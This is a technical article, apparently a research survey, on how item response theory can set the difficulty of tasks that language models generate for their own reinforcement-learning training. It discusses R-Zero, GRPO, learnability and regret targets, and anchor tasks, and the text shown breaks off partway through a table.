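# Using item response theory to calibrate the difficulty of self-generated training tasks

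## Self-generated curricula and the item response model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place the difficulty of test questions and the ability of test takers on one numerical scale. It comes from psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological measurement. Most large national and international school assessments, including PISA, use it to report their results (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Item Response Theory*, 2021). Machine learning researchers have since used IRT with AI models as the test takers. One use is in AI systems that write their own training tasks and must keep them neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained.

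Such a system runs an automatic curriculum, a procedure that chooses or produces the next training tasks according to how the learner (the model being trained) is doing. The older alternative is a curriculum that a person designs in advance. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering*, describe a four-stage example for a program that answers questions about pictures, in which the designers sorted questions by the number of reasoning steps. They object that questions with the same number of steps can differ a good deal in difficulty, and that a person may misjudge which questions are hard for a model. They object mainly that the order never changes, whatever the learner has mastered.

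An automatic curriculum can use human-written tasks, but expert-written problems with reliable answers are slow and expensive to make, which is partly why it helps to have the system write its own. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add that good human examples are scarce, and that if AI ever surpasses human intelligence, it may have little left to learn from human tasks. The last argument is speculative, but the limited supply of problems affects any laboratory that trains a model by trial and error, because the model stops learning from a problem once it solves it every time.

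### One full loop: R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single language model and no training tasks. It makes two copies of the model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Other papers call the Challenger a proposer or questioner and the Solver a student, but we use "generator" and "learner" for all of them. The two copies take turns training, and each one's weights are frozen while the other trains.

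The generator goes first. Its prompt asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, but that instruction never changes, so the adjustment to the learner has to come from the reward. For each question $x$ the frozen learner produces ten rollouts, a rollout being one sampled attempt. The most common final answer among the ten becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that the system treats as correct. The share of rollouts that agree with it is $\hat p(x)$, and the generator earns

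$$r(x) = 1 - 2\left|\hat p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

If five of the ten answers agree, the reward is 1, the maximum. If seven agree, it is 0.6, and if all ten agree, it is 0. Two further rules prevent the generator from gaming the reward. A question in the wrong format earns nothing, and a question that shares much of its wording with others in the same batch loses reward in proportion to the size of the group of similar questions.

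After five training steps, the generator writes 8,000 candidate questions. The learner attempts each one ten times, and the system keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label, an agreement of 0.3 to 0.7. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same authors, gives R-Zero's band as 0.3 to 0.8. The learner then trains for fifteen steps on the remaining questions. Each rollout receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The cycle then repeats with the improved learner.

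This is a curriculum because the generator's reward depends on the learner's current state. A type of question that split the learner's answers evenly in the first round may get ten identical answers in the third, and by then it earns no reward. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar loop to models that search for information, and likewise explains that simple questions earn less and less reward as the solver improves, which pushes the proposer towards harder ones.

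No human or outside program checks the answers, so $\hat p$ measures agreement, not correctness. If five of ten rollouts agree on a wrong answer, the question earns the full reward and passes the filter, and the learner trains towards the mistake. Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as the truth. As the questions got harder, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% in round one to 69% in round two and 63% in round three.

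Three rounds of the loop nonetheless raised the average score of one four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on standard mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points before a later collapse. When Huang and colleagues switched off the agreement filter, the mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 and the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 26.69. They note that very low agreement is often a symptom of an ambiguous or broken question, so the filter selects for question quality as well as difficulty. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the loss came from poorly chosen difficulty and how much from bad questions.

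*Absolute Zero* avoids the voting problem by using only tasks about short computer programs. A Python interpreter runs the code, rejects invalid tasks and supplies the true answer. A single model plays both roles. For each task it proposes, it receives a reward of one minus the learner's success rate, or zero if the learner always or never succeeds.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses R-Zero's reward and repetition penalty unchanged. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a second term to the reward that rewards the generator when several variants of the solver disagree.

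### Why a uniform group teaches nothing

One reason to want tasks on the frontier, where the learner sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, is the way Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) works. GRPO is the algorithm that trains both halves of R-Zero.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. A correct answer to a trivial question is no achievement, so GRPO compares the model's attempts at the same question. The model produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each rollout receives an "advantage" based on how its reward compares with the others in the group.

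$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of the words in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, by an amount that scales with the advantage.

R-Zero uses groups of five answers for its learner. If two of the five are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The five attempts have still used computation, but the update contains only a penalty term that keeps the model close to its earlier version.

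*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed pool of about 17,000 mathematics problems. As training went on, the share of problems that the model solved in every rollout kept rising, so each batch held fewer problems it could learn from. DAPO therefore discarded problems with a success rate of 0 or 1 and kept sampling until the batch was full of problems with rates in between. With this change, the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition exam, rose from 42 to 50. This was the last of several changes added one after another, so the gain might have been different if they had been added in another order.

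A uniform group is a fact about a sample, though, and the task behind it may be perfectly useful. If the learner's true pass rate on a task is $p$ (the probability that it solves the task on a given attempt), the chance that $G$ independent rollouts all come out alike is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The chance that all five rollouts in a group succeed or all five fail is about 6% when $p = 0.5$ and 59% when $p = 0.9$ or $p = 0.1$. With sixteen rollouts, as in *DAPO*, the 59% falls to 19%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects to discarding such groups because, with a fixed group size, hard problems are statistically bound to drop out, even if the learner might gain a lot from a rare success. It spends more rollouts on hard problems instead.

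GRPO also gives extra weight to rare successes. With one right answer in five, the standard deviation is only 0.4, so the one success gets an advantage of +2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. GRPO therefore rules out pass rates of 0 and 1 but doesn't determine which pass rate in between is best.

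### The Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models

A pass rate describes one learner meeting one task. IRT tries to explain it by two separate numbers, the learner's ability, $\theta$, and the task's difficulty, $b$. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

Only the difference $\theta - b$ matters. Where ability equals difficulty, the learner succeeds half the time. The formula is easier to read turned round, in terms of the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

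$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b.$$

Ability and difficulty are therefore both measured in logits. Raising a learner's ability by one logit multiplies its odds of success on every task by $e$, about 2.72.

In the Rasch model every task responds to ability in the same way. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL), which Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968, gives each task a discrimination, $a$, as well:

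$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing parameter, $c$, for tasks that a learner can get right by luck:

$$p = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

The three formulas nest. As *Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models* (2024) sets out, setting $c = 0$ turns the 3PL into the 2PL, and then fixing $a = 1$ for every task gives the Rasch model back. (Some authors, Chen and colleagues included, write $d + a\theta$ in place of $a(\theta - b)$. The curve is the same, with $b = -d/a$.)

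This example uses one task of difficulty $b = 1$ and learners at three abilities. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from an experiment.

| Ability θ | Rasch (a = 1, c = 0) | Steeper (a = 2, c = 0) | Flatter (a = 0.5, c = 0) | With guessing (a = 1, c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

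Plotted against ability, each column is an S-shaped curve. Changing $b$ slides the curve left or right without altering its shape: had the difficulty been 2, the Rasch column would have read 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50. Discrimination sets how steeply the curve climbs, and without guessing its slope at the midpoint is $a/4$. On the steep task, two logits of ability take a learner from probable failure to probable success. On the flat one the same two logits move the pass rate from 0.38 to 0.62, so a success there is weak evidence of anything. (The amount that one response reveals about ability has a name, item information, and it grows with $a$.)

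The guessing parameter $c$ sets the minimum pass rate. A learner with no relevant ability still passes a four-option multiple-choice question about a quarter of the time, and at $\theta = b$ the pass rate is $(1 + c)/2$ instead of one half. A loop that selects tasks by pass rate therefore has to account for guessing. On a task with $a = 1$ and $c = 0.25$, a learner that passes half the time is about 0.7 logits below the task's difficulty. On a yes-or-no task with $c = 0.5$, blind guessing gives a pass rate of one half, so a filter that looks for maximum uncertainty will select tasks on which the learner is only guessing. Free-form numerical answers, such as those R-Zero asks for, keep $c$ close to zero.

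All three models assume that one number is enough to describe the learner's ability on the tasks in question, and that once this number is known, success on one task does not further predict success on another. Psychometricians call the second assumption local independence. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model that is good at algebra and poor at geometry. Multidimensional versions of the models give the learner several abilities.

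In one respect, however, language models suit the theory better than people do. The older classical test theory defines a person's true score as the average over endless repetitions of the same test, imagining that the person forgets the questions each time. Real pupils remember, so the tenth answer to the same question tells a researcher little. A model with frozen weights starts each rollout with no memory of the earlier ones, so a researcher can estimate its pass rate on a task as precisely as the available compute allows.

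### The zero point is a convention

The scale has no natural origin. Add any constant $k$ to every ability and every difficulty, and the difference between them stays where it was:

$$(\theta + k) - (b + k) = \theta - b.$$

A learner at 2 facing a task at 1 has the same 73% chance of success as a learner at 102 facing a task at 101. The 2PL and 3PL use the same difference between ability and difficulty, so adding a constant to every ability and difficulty does not change their predictions either, and no amount of response data can determine the origin of the scale. *Item-response theory models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program Stan, sets the origin by assuming in advance that abilities and difficulties cluster around zero. In the 2PL and 3PL the size of the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every $\theta$ and $b$ while halving every $a$ does not change the predictions.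 The usual fix is to set the mean of the test takers' abilities to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

This is a technicality for a school exam but a more serious problem for a learner that changes between rounds. If a researcher calibrates each round separately and sets the average ability to zero each time, the learner's estimated ability will be zero in every round, however much it has learned. An ability of 1.3 is meaningful only relative to the tasks or models that fix the scale.

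### What a pass rate mixes together

R-Zero guides its curriculum by agreement and *Absolute Zero* by success rate, and both measures depend on the learner as well as the task. If the success rate drops, the tasks may have become harder or the learner worse. If it stays at one half, ability and difficulty may have risen together, or neither may have changed. In the Rasch model, a pass rate of 0.5 implies that ability $\theta$ equals difficulty $b$ but doesn't determine their common value.

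Ability can be separated from difficulty by having different learners attempt the same tasks. The difficulty cancels when two learners attempt one task, leaving a logit difference of $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, and the ability cancels when one learner attempts two tasks, leaving $b_2 - b_1$. Chen and colleagues consider this separation of person and item perhaps the key advantage of IRT over the older theory, because a tester who knows the difficulties can compare people who never saw the same questions.

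There is some precedent in machine learning. In their 2020 study of visual concepts, Li and colleagues treated saved snapshots of one model as separate test takers, estimated the model's competence on each concept and the concept's difficulty, and used both estimates to choose training questions. Their learner needed 40% of the training data and converged three times faster than other leading methods. But the questions came from CLEVR, a fixed set about synthetic scenes of simple objects, and the system did not write new ones.

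R-Zero does not separate question difficulty from learner ability, but its measurements show how a system that did could benefit. Huang and colleagues gave the questions from each round to the base model and to the learner as it stood after each round. The figures are the percentages of answers scored correct against GPT-4o's.

| Questions from | Base model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
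|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Round 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Round 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |

In each round, the generator targets its questions at the learner from the previous round. The targeted learners scored 48.0, 53.0 and 45.0, but those scores alone don't show whether the learner improved, because the questions also changed. Elsewhere in the table, the round-one learner's score falls from 59.0 to 47.0 as the questions change, so the questions got harder. On the round-three questions, the final learner beats the base model by 6.5 points, so the learner probably got better.

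The Rasch model makes a stricter prediction, that the increase in difficulty from the first set to the third should be the same number of logits for every learner. If we crudely treat each set as a single task, the increase is about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.43 logits for the three trained learners and only 0.16 for the base model. With 200 questions in a set, each estimate is uncertain by about 0.2 logits, so the discrepancy may be noise. It may also be real, because the trained learners had practised on questions from the round-one generator and the base model had not. A single ability number cannot represent an advantage on one kind of question.

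## Choosing which difficulty to aim for

With ability and difficulty on one scale, a designer can ask for tasks at any distance from the learner's ability. In the Rasch model, that distance determines the pass rate $p$, so choosing a difficulty means choosing $p$. Two of the systems described above favor different values. R-Zero's reward peaks at one half, whereas the reward in *Absolute Zero* is highest for tasks that the learner almost never solves.

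### Candidate targets

One candidate is the variance of the reward. A rollout that earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance

$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call this quantity learnability. They read $p$ as the chance that the learner has a success to learn from and $1-p$ as the room it has left to improve, so the product estimates how much improvement to expect from the task.

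Another is the chance that a GRPO group of $G$ rollouts is mixed, with both successes and failures:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

This also peaks at one half, but its curve is much flatter. The figures below apply the formulas to groups of eight. The last column is the average absolute advantage in a group, counting uniform groups as zero.

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance of a mixed group | Average absolute advantage |
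|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.992 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.942 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.570 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.149 | 0.10 |

Moving the target success rate from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the variance by 64% but the chance of a mixed group by only 43%. A designer who only wants to avoid wasted groups has little reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3. The absolute advantage falls faster than the chance of a mixed group but more slowly than the variance. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the absolute advantage as a stand-in for how much the learner gains from a task, because the size of the gradient scales with it. *Learning on the Job* (2025) notes that its expected value is largest at a success rate of 50%.

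Regret is the gap between the best return any policy could achieve on a task and the learner's own return. On a pass-or-fail task that the best policy would always pass, regret is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the learner's probability of passing. On an impossible task, it is zero. Maximising regret therefore means finding the hardest tasks that are still solvable, which requires telling them from impossible ones.

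Learning progress is the pass rate after training on a task minus the pass rate before. It is the most direct of the candidates, but it takes the most compute to measure. Suppose a learner solves a task about half the time and training adds five percentage points. Measuring that gain with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 800 rollouts before training and 800 after.

Psychometricians, who want to measure a test taker and not to teach one, choose items by their information, the precision that one response adds to the estimate of ability. In the two-parameter model it is

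$$a^2 p(1-p).$$

### One number with three meanings

The expression $p(1-p)$ appears in both the learnability formula and the information formula, and in the Rasch model the two are identical. Differentiating the Rasch curve gives the slope of success against ability:

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p).$$

The information about ability in a pass-or-fail response is the square of this slope divided by the variance of the response. A steep slope means that a small difference in ability produces a large difference in success, and a high variance makes that difference harder to detect. In the Rasch model, the information is $[p(1-p)]^2 / [p(1-p)] = p(1-p)$. So $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the reward, the information about ability and the rate at which success rises with ability.

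When tasks differ in discrimination, the best ones for measuring a learner aren't necessarily the best for training it. The variance stays at $p(1-p)$, but the slope becomes $a\,p(1-p)$ and the information becomes $a^2p(1-p)$. At a pass rate of one half, a task with $a = 2$ carries sixteen times the information of a task with $a = 0.5$, although both give GRPO the same mix of rewards. A task with $a = 2$ that the learner fails nine times in ten is still more informative (0.36) than a task with $a = 1$ that it solves half the time (0.25).

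A steep curve has a drawback for training. With $a = 1$, the pass rate rises from 0.18 to 0.82 over three logits of ability. With $a = 2$, it takes only one and a half, so the steeper task stays on the frontier for half as much growth in ability. A loop that picks training tasks by information will therefore favour steep tasks, which the learner outgrows sooner.

Guessing separates the targets further. In the three-parameter model with guessing parameter $c$, the pass rate that maximises information is $(1 + \sqrt{1 + 8c})/4$. For four-option questions, with $c = 0.25$, this is about 0.68, while the reward variance still peaks at a pass rate of 0.5.

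### Regret in simulated environments

Much of the experience with these targets comes from unsupervised environment design, a branch of reinforcement learning in which a program generates mazes, terrain or other simulated worlds for a learner to train in. Each world, called a level, serves as a task.

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a generator and a second learner alongside the first. The generator's reward is the second learner's return minus the first's, so it is rewarded for levels that the second can solve and the first cannot. This difference approximates regret, which is useful in theory because if the generator and learner reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the learner can solve every solvable level (given certain conditions on the rewards). But *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment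 Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing in PAIRED guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) works without the second learner. It draws levels at random, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for further training. ACCEL, a later method, also makes small random edits to levels that scored well. Both methods estimate regret from the learner's value function, which predicts the reward still to come. One score, positive value loss, averages how far the results exceeded the predictions. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the prediction from the best return so far on the level.

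Rutherford and colleagues tested whether these scores identify useful levels. They used JaxNav, a two-dimensional world where a robot steers around obstacles using a simulated laser range-finder, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but with so much scatter that it ranked solved levels alongside useful ones. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the scores correlate with success rate and not with regret. The levels in the buffers are better evidence than the correlations. The learner already succeeded 84–85% of the time on levels in PLR's buffers and 94–97% on those in ACCEL's.

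Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, draws several thousand random levels, runs the learner on each to estimate $p$, and trains on the levels with the highest $p(1-p)$ before drawing again. The average success rate on the selected levels was 59%. Rutherford and colleagues compared the method with others in four settings: JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with several robots, the standard Minigrid mazes, and XLand-Minigrid, where the rules change from task to task. In three of these settings, they sampled levels at random and compared the methods on the levels where each trained learner did worst. Sampling for Learnability did best on these levels in all three, though with one robot the methods had similar average scores across all levels. It also outperformed the other methods with several robots.

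They also tried true regret, scoring levels at $1-p$ and including only those they knew to be solvable. This did about as well as learnability. Without the solvability check, the same score did badly because it favoured impossible levels. Regret therefore seems a sound target when a designer can certify that a task has a solution, which is seldom possible when a language model has just invented the task.

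A further experiment moved the peak of the learnability curve away from one half. A peak at 0.6 worked best in JaxNav, performance fell slightly as the peak moved higher, and a peak at 0.99 did poorly. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 was worse than $p(1-p)$ but still beat the older methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from discarding levels the agent always or never solves, and less from the exact position of the peak.

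### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The learnability formula needs a pass-or-fail outcome, so in later work on environment design, Monette and colleagues replaced it with the variance of returns, which reduces to $p(1-p)$ in the pass-or-fail case. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three environments, though their proof of convergence covers regret and not learnability. They also stress that regret estimates can be misleading. If chance or missing information prevents any learner from scoring above 0.7 on a level where the maximum is 1, a regret estimate that takes 1 as the optimum never falls below 0.3, so the level still looks useful when the learner has nothing left to learn from it.

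*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out another gap in learnability, which gives feasible tasks a score of zero if the learner has yet to solve them ($p = 0$). Estimating success rates also takes many rollouts. This was a minor problem for Rutherford and colleagues, who could run up to 25,000 simulations in parallel, but it is a serious one for a language model. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, need fewer rollouts. Their regret estimate compares the best prospects the learner had at any point in an attempt with what it went on to achieve. It finds rare hard levels, such as mazes where a locked door blocks the only path, better than the older scores do. Because the estimate can also rate impossible levels highly, they set the score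 of any never-solved level to zero, so their method also misses feasible levels that the learner has yet to solve.

Two other methods go beyond the pass rate and consider how training on a level affects the learner. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) gives a level higher priority when training on it is followed by lower estimated regret on other levels. Combined with a better regret estimate, this raised the mean solve rate on unseen mazes by 22% relative to ACCEL after the same number of updates, and took 6% more computing time. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes a trial update on each candidate level and scores the level by how far the learner's parameters move. With the top and bottom quarters of results left out, its learner averaged 0.964 on unseen Minigrid mazes, against 0.808 for the best rival. PACE's derivation assumes one small step along the exact gradient, but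 in practice noise in the update also moves the parameters, so a large change may not mean progress.

Learnability itself remains in use. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) applies $p(1-p)$ to choose among generated environments.

### Does a pass rate of one half teach most?

Several theoretical results for language models favor tasks with intermediate pass rates. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proves that noise swamps the gradient when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) derives an upper bound on learning efficiency that is quadratic in accuracy and peaks at 50%. These results describe how strong a task's training signal is at a given moment. They don't show how long the task will keep providing that signal or how the update affects performance on other tasks.

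The slope of the Rasch curve also makes the middle look better than it is. An equal gain in ability raises the pass rate most on tasks near one half, so an experiment that reports percentage points will tend to find the most "learning" there. Data from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, show the size of the effect. They put six language models through three rounds of fine-tuning on their own correct answers to school mathematics problems, a simpler procedure than GRPO. The model that started at 19% gained 17 points, and the one that started at 85% gained fewer than 8. Treating the problem set as a single task, those gains come to 0.89 and 0.81 logits, which is hardly a difference. (The models differ in much besides their starting scores, so this can't isolate the effect of difficulty.)

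Training did not help at either extreme. The model that started at 98% got slightly worse, and on a harder set of problems the smallest model started at 3% and ended no higher. In Liu and colleagues' theory, training on hard tasks fails because there are too few correct answers to train on.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found that models improved most when trained on the hardest tasks in a fixed pool. They estimated each problem's pass rate from five or ten rollouts by the untrained model, then compared GRPO training on four subsets, each a tenth of the pool: the hardest problems, the easiest, those nearest the median, and a random sample. On grade-school word problems, Qwen3-14B gained 39 percentage points from the hardest tenth, 35 from the random one, 24 from the median one and 8 from the easiest. The hardest tenth also gave the best results for the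 other two models in the main comparison and on a second task about tracking objects as they change places.

This result is weaker evidence against aiming for the middle of the range than it seems, because "medium" meant the middle of the pool, not a pass rate of one half. For Qwen3-4B, groups on the medium word problems were mixed in only 24.5% of training steps, so most of those problems must have been easy from the start or soon become so. The hardest problems gave mixed groups in 34.1% of steps, and Pikus and colleagues attribute their advantage to staying useful for longer. When they repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, the hardest tenth beat the medium tenth by less than a point. On a harder competition, the advantage was 40% against 33% on 15 questions, a difference of one question, which is too small to support either choice.

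The Rasch model shows why tasks kept throughout training should start with a pass rate below one half. Suppose that ability rises steadily by three logits during training. Because $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the pass rate against ability, its average over the run is the total rise in the pass rate divided by three. A task that starts at a pass rate of 0.5 ends at 0.95, which gives an average of 0.15. One that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.69, which gives 0.20. The best starting pass rate is 0.18, which puts the task's difficulty midway between the learner's initial and final abilities. The figures are illustrative, but they show how harder tasks can succeed in a fixed set even though a pass rate of one half is best at any given moment. Starting with a low pass rate matters less if the training loop replaces its tasks every few updates.

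The best difficulty also depends on how success is measured. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes splitting a pool of problems by difficulty and training a separate model on each part. Hard problems did little to improve accuracy on a single attempt, but they raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, while easy problems lowered it. Very long training on hard problems made the model forget easy ones. The learning rule matters as well. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the formula for the advantage determines which difficulty receives the most gradient, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective that gives harder prompts more weight than GRPO does.

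### Transfer between difficulties

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used IRT to study how training at one difficulty affects performance at others. They fitted a Rasch model to the responses of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, sorted each benchmark into ten bins by difficulty, and fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time. Improvements were largest on neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, and sometimes the trained model did worse on distant bins than it had before training. On one benchmark, training on the hardest questions reduced performance on the easy ones. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may transfer better. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, the model improved as much on software tasks it had never trained on as on those it had.

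If learning spreads mainly to nearby difficulties, a curriculum needs to avoid large gaps in difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a very small transformer trained on problems of mixed length. When difficulty increased smoothly, progress on easier problems made slightly harder ones learnable. Large jumps in difficulty produced long plateaus. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an eight-billion-parameter model. They varied how strictly training moved from easy to medium to hard problems over three rounds, and compared these schedules with a baseline that mixed all difficulties in every round. A partly mixed schedule beat strict stages on nine of the ten problem types for which they report results. On one type, finding the nearest integer root, strict stages ended 6.6 points below the baseline, while a less strict schedule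 ended 2.5 points above it.

*When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026) tests whether feedback from the learner improves on a planned schedule. The task, Countdown, is to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from two to five given numbers. Both schedules sample mostly around a central difficulty that moves from two numbers towards five. In the closed-loop version, a controller tests the learner every 100 steps on 100 held-out puzzles of each size. It raises the difficulty faster if the learner is ahead of set thresholds, slows down if the learner is behind, and widens the range of sizes if accuracy on the easier puzzles has dropped.

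A three-billion-parameter model averaged 42.4% accuracy over four runs with feedback, 35.0% with the fixed schedule and 26.4% with GRPO alone. Feedback beat the fixed schedule in all four runs, but the results varied so widely between runs that Pant and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. They had also used one of the four random seeds to tune the controller. GRPO alone collapsed to 7.7% in two runs, which accounts for most of its deficit. In the one run they timed, feedback raised the training time from 11.5 to 12.9 hours.

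The study supports adapting to the learner more than any particular pass rate. The controller sped up once accuracy reached 60% on two-number puzzles, 30% on three, 15% on four and 8% on five, so on the harder puzzles it did so long before the learner could solve half of them. Pant and colleagues say the gains over the fixed schedule were largest at three and four numbers, which fits the theory about intermediate difficulty. Their averages only partly support this, since the gain was 9.6 points on two-number puzzles and 6.9 on four-number ones. In the run with the highest accuracy, the controller moved practice from three and four numbers to five, and accuracy on three-number puzzles still rose.

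### Setting a target

None of these experiments compared pass-rate targets in a loop where a language model writes its own problems, so a designer has to test the choice of target. A range of pass rates is easier to justify than a single value. With eight rollouts per group, any task with a pass rate between about 0.18 and 0.82 produces both successes and failures at least 80% of the time. In the Rasch model, that range covers every task within 1.5 logits of the learner's ability. The harder, lower half of the range suits tasks that will stay in use for many updates, while some easier tasks from the upper half guard against forgetting. If the learner must eventually handle a particular difficulty, the range should move towards it in small steps.

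To turn a chosen pass rate into a difficulty, solve the response model for $b$:

$$b = \theta - \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p - c}{1 - p}.$$

For a free-answer task with $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, a target success probability of 0.3 requires a difficulty 0.85 logits above the learner's ability. With $a = 2$, the distance is half that.

The result holds only for the learner and the conditions that produced the estimates. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that switching models moved 32.3% of 15,470 problems between "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved", though with eight rollouts per problem, chance alone would have moved some of them. The limit on response length also affects difficulty, because a model that runs out of space fails a problem it might otherwise solve. Even an accurate pass rate doesn't fully predict how a task will affect training, since *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role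 of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that tasks in the same difficulty range can have very different effects.

A small share of the rollouts should go to tasks that the learner has never solved, because it may still be able to learn them. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that training improved performance on prompts that earlier work had labelled unlearnable, at about a third of the rate for learnable prompts.

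Tasks for measuring the learner need to be chosen separately, to maximise $a^2p(1-p)$, or its three-parameter counterpart where guessing is possible. Steep tasks are useful for this even if the learner would quickly outgrow them in training.

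## Collecting responses that separate ability from difficulty

A designer needs an estimate of the learner's ability, on the same scale as task difficulty, to convert a target pass rate into a difficulty. A loop that always hits its target pass rate doesn't provide that estimate.

Suppose that in every round the generator writes new tasks for the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the learner). Only that checkpoint attempts them, and it passes exactly half. In the Rasch model, three rounds of such data amount to

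$$\theta_1 - b_1 = 0, \qquad \theta_2 - b_2 = 0, \qquad \theta_3 - b_3 = 0.$$

These equations hold if the learner's ability and the difficulty of its tasks both stay at 0. They also hold if both rise from 0 to 2 to 4, or if both steadily fall together. Extra rollouts give a more precise estimate of each zero difference between ability and difficulty, but they don't help distinguish these histories.

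Psychometricians met the same problem in human testing. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, gives an example in which persons A and B answer items 1 and 2, persons C and D answer items 3 and 4, and each person gets one right. The four scores are equal, but if items 3 and 4 are harder, C and D are more able. A researcher who notices this too late can only add an assumption, such as that the two groups have equal average ability or that the two sets of items have equal average difficulty. In a training loop, these assumptions mean, respectively, that the learner didn't improve or that the tasks didn't get harder.

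### Anchor tasks

The simplest repair is a set of anchor tasks, which every checkpoint attempts and which never change or enter training. As an illustration, take 100 anchors of equal difficulty, with eight rollouts on each. An early checkpoint passes 30% of its 800 attempts and a later one passes 60%. The difficulty of the anchors cancels, so the gain in ability is

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = 1.25 \text{ logits}.$$

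If each checkpoint also passes half of the tasks newly written for it, the later tasks must be 1.25 logits harder than the earlier ones. With $n$ attempts per checkpoint, the standard error from rollout noise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,p_1(1-p_1)} + \frac{1}{n\,p_2(1-p_2)}},$$

which is about 0.11 logits for $n = 800$.

That figure includes only the random variation in rollouts on these 100 tasks. Training may help more on some anchors than on others, so a different 100 might have shown a different gain. If the gain varies between anchors with a standard deviation of one logit, the choice of anchors adds further error, whose size depends on how the designer divides the 800 attempts.

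| Anchors × rollouts | Error from rollouts | Error from choice of anchors | Combined |
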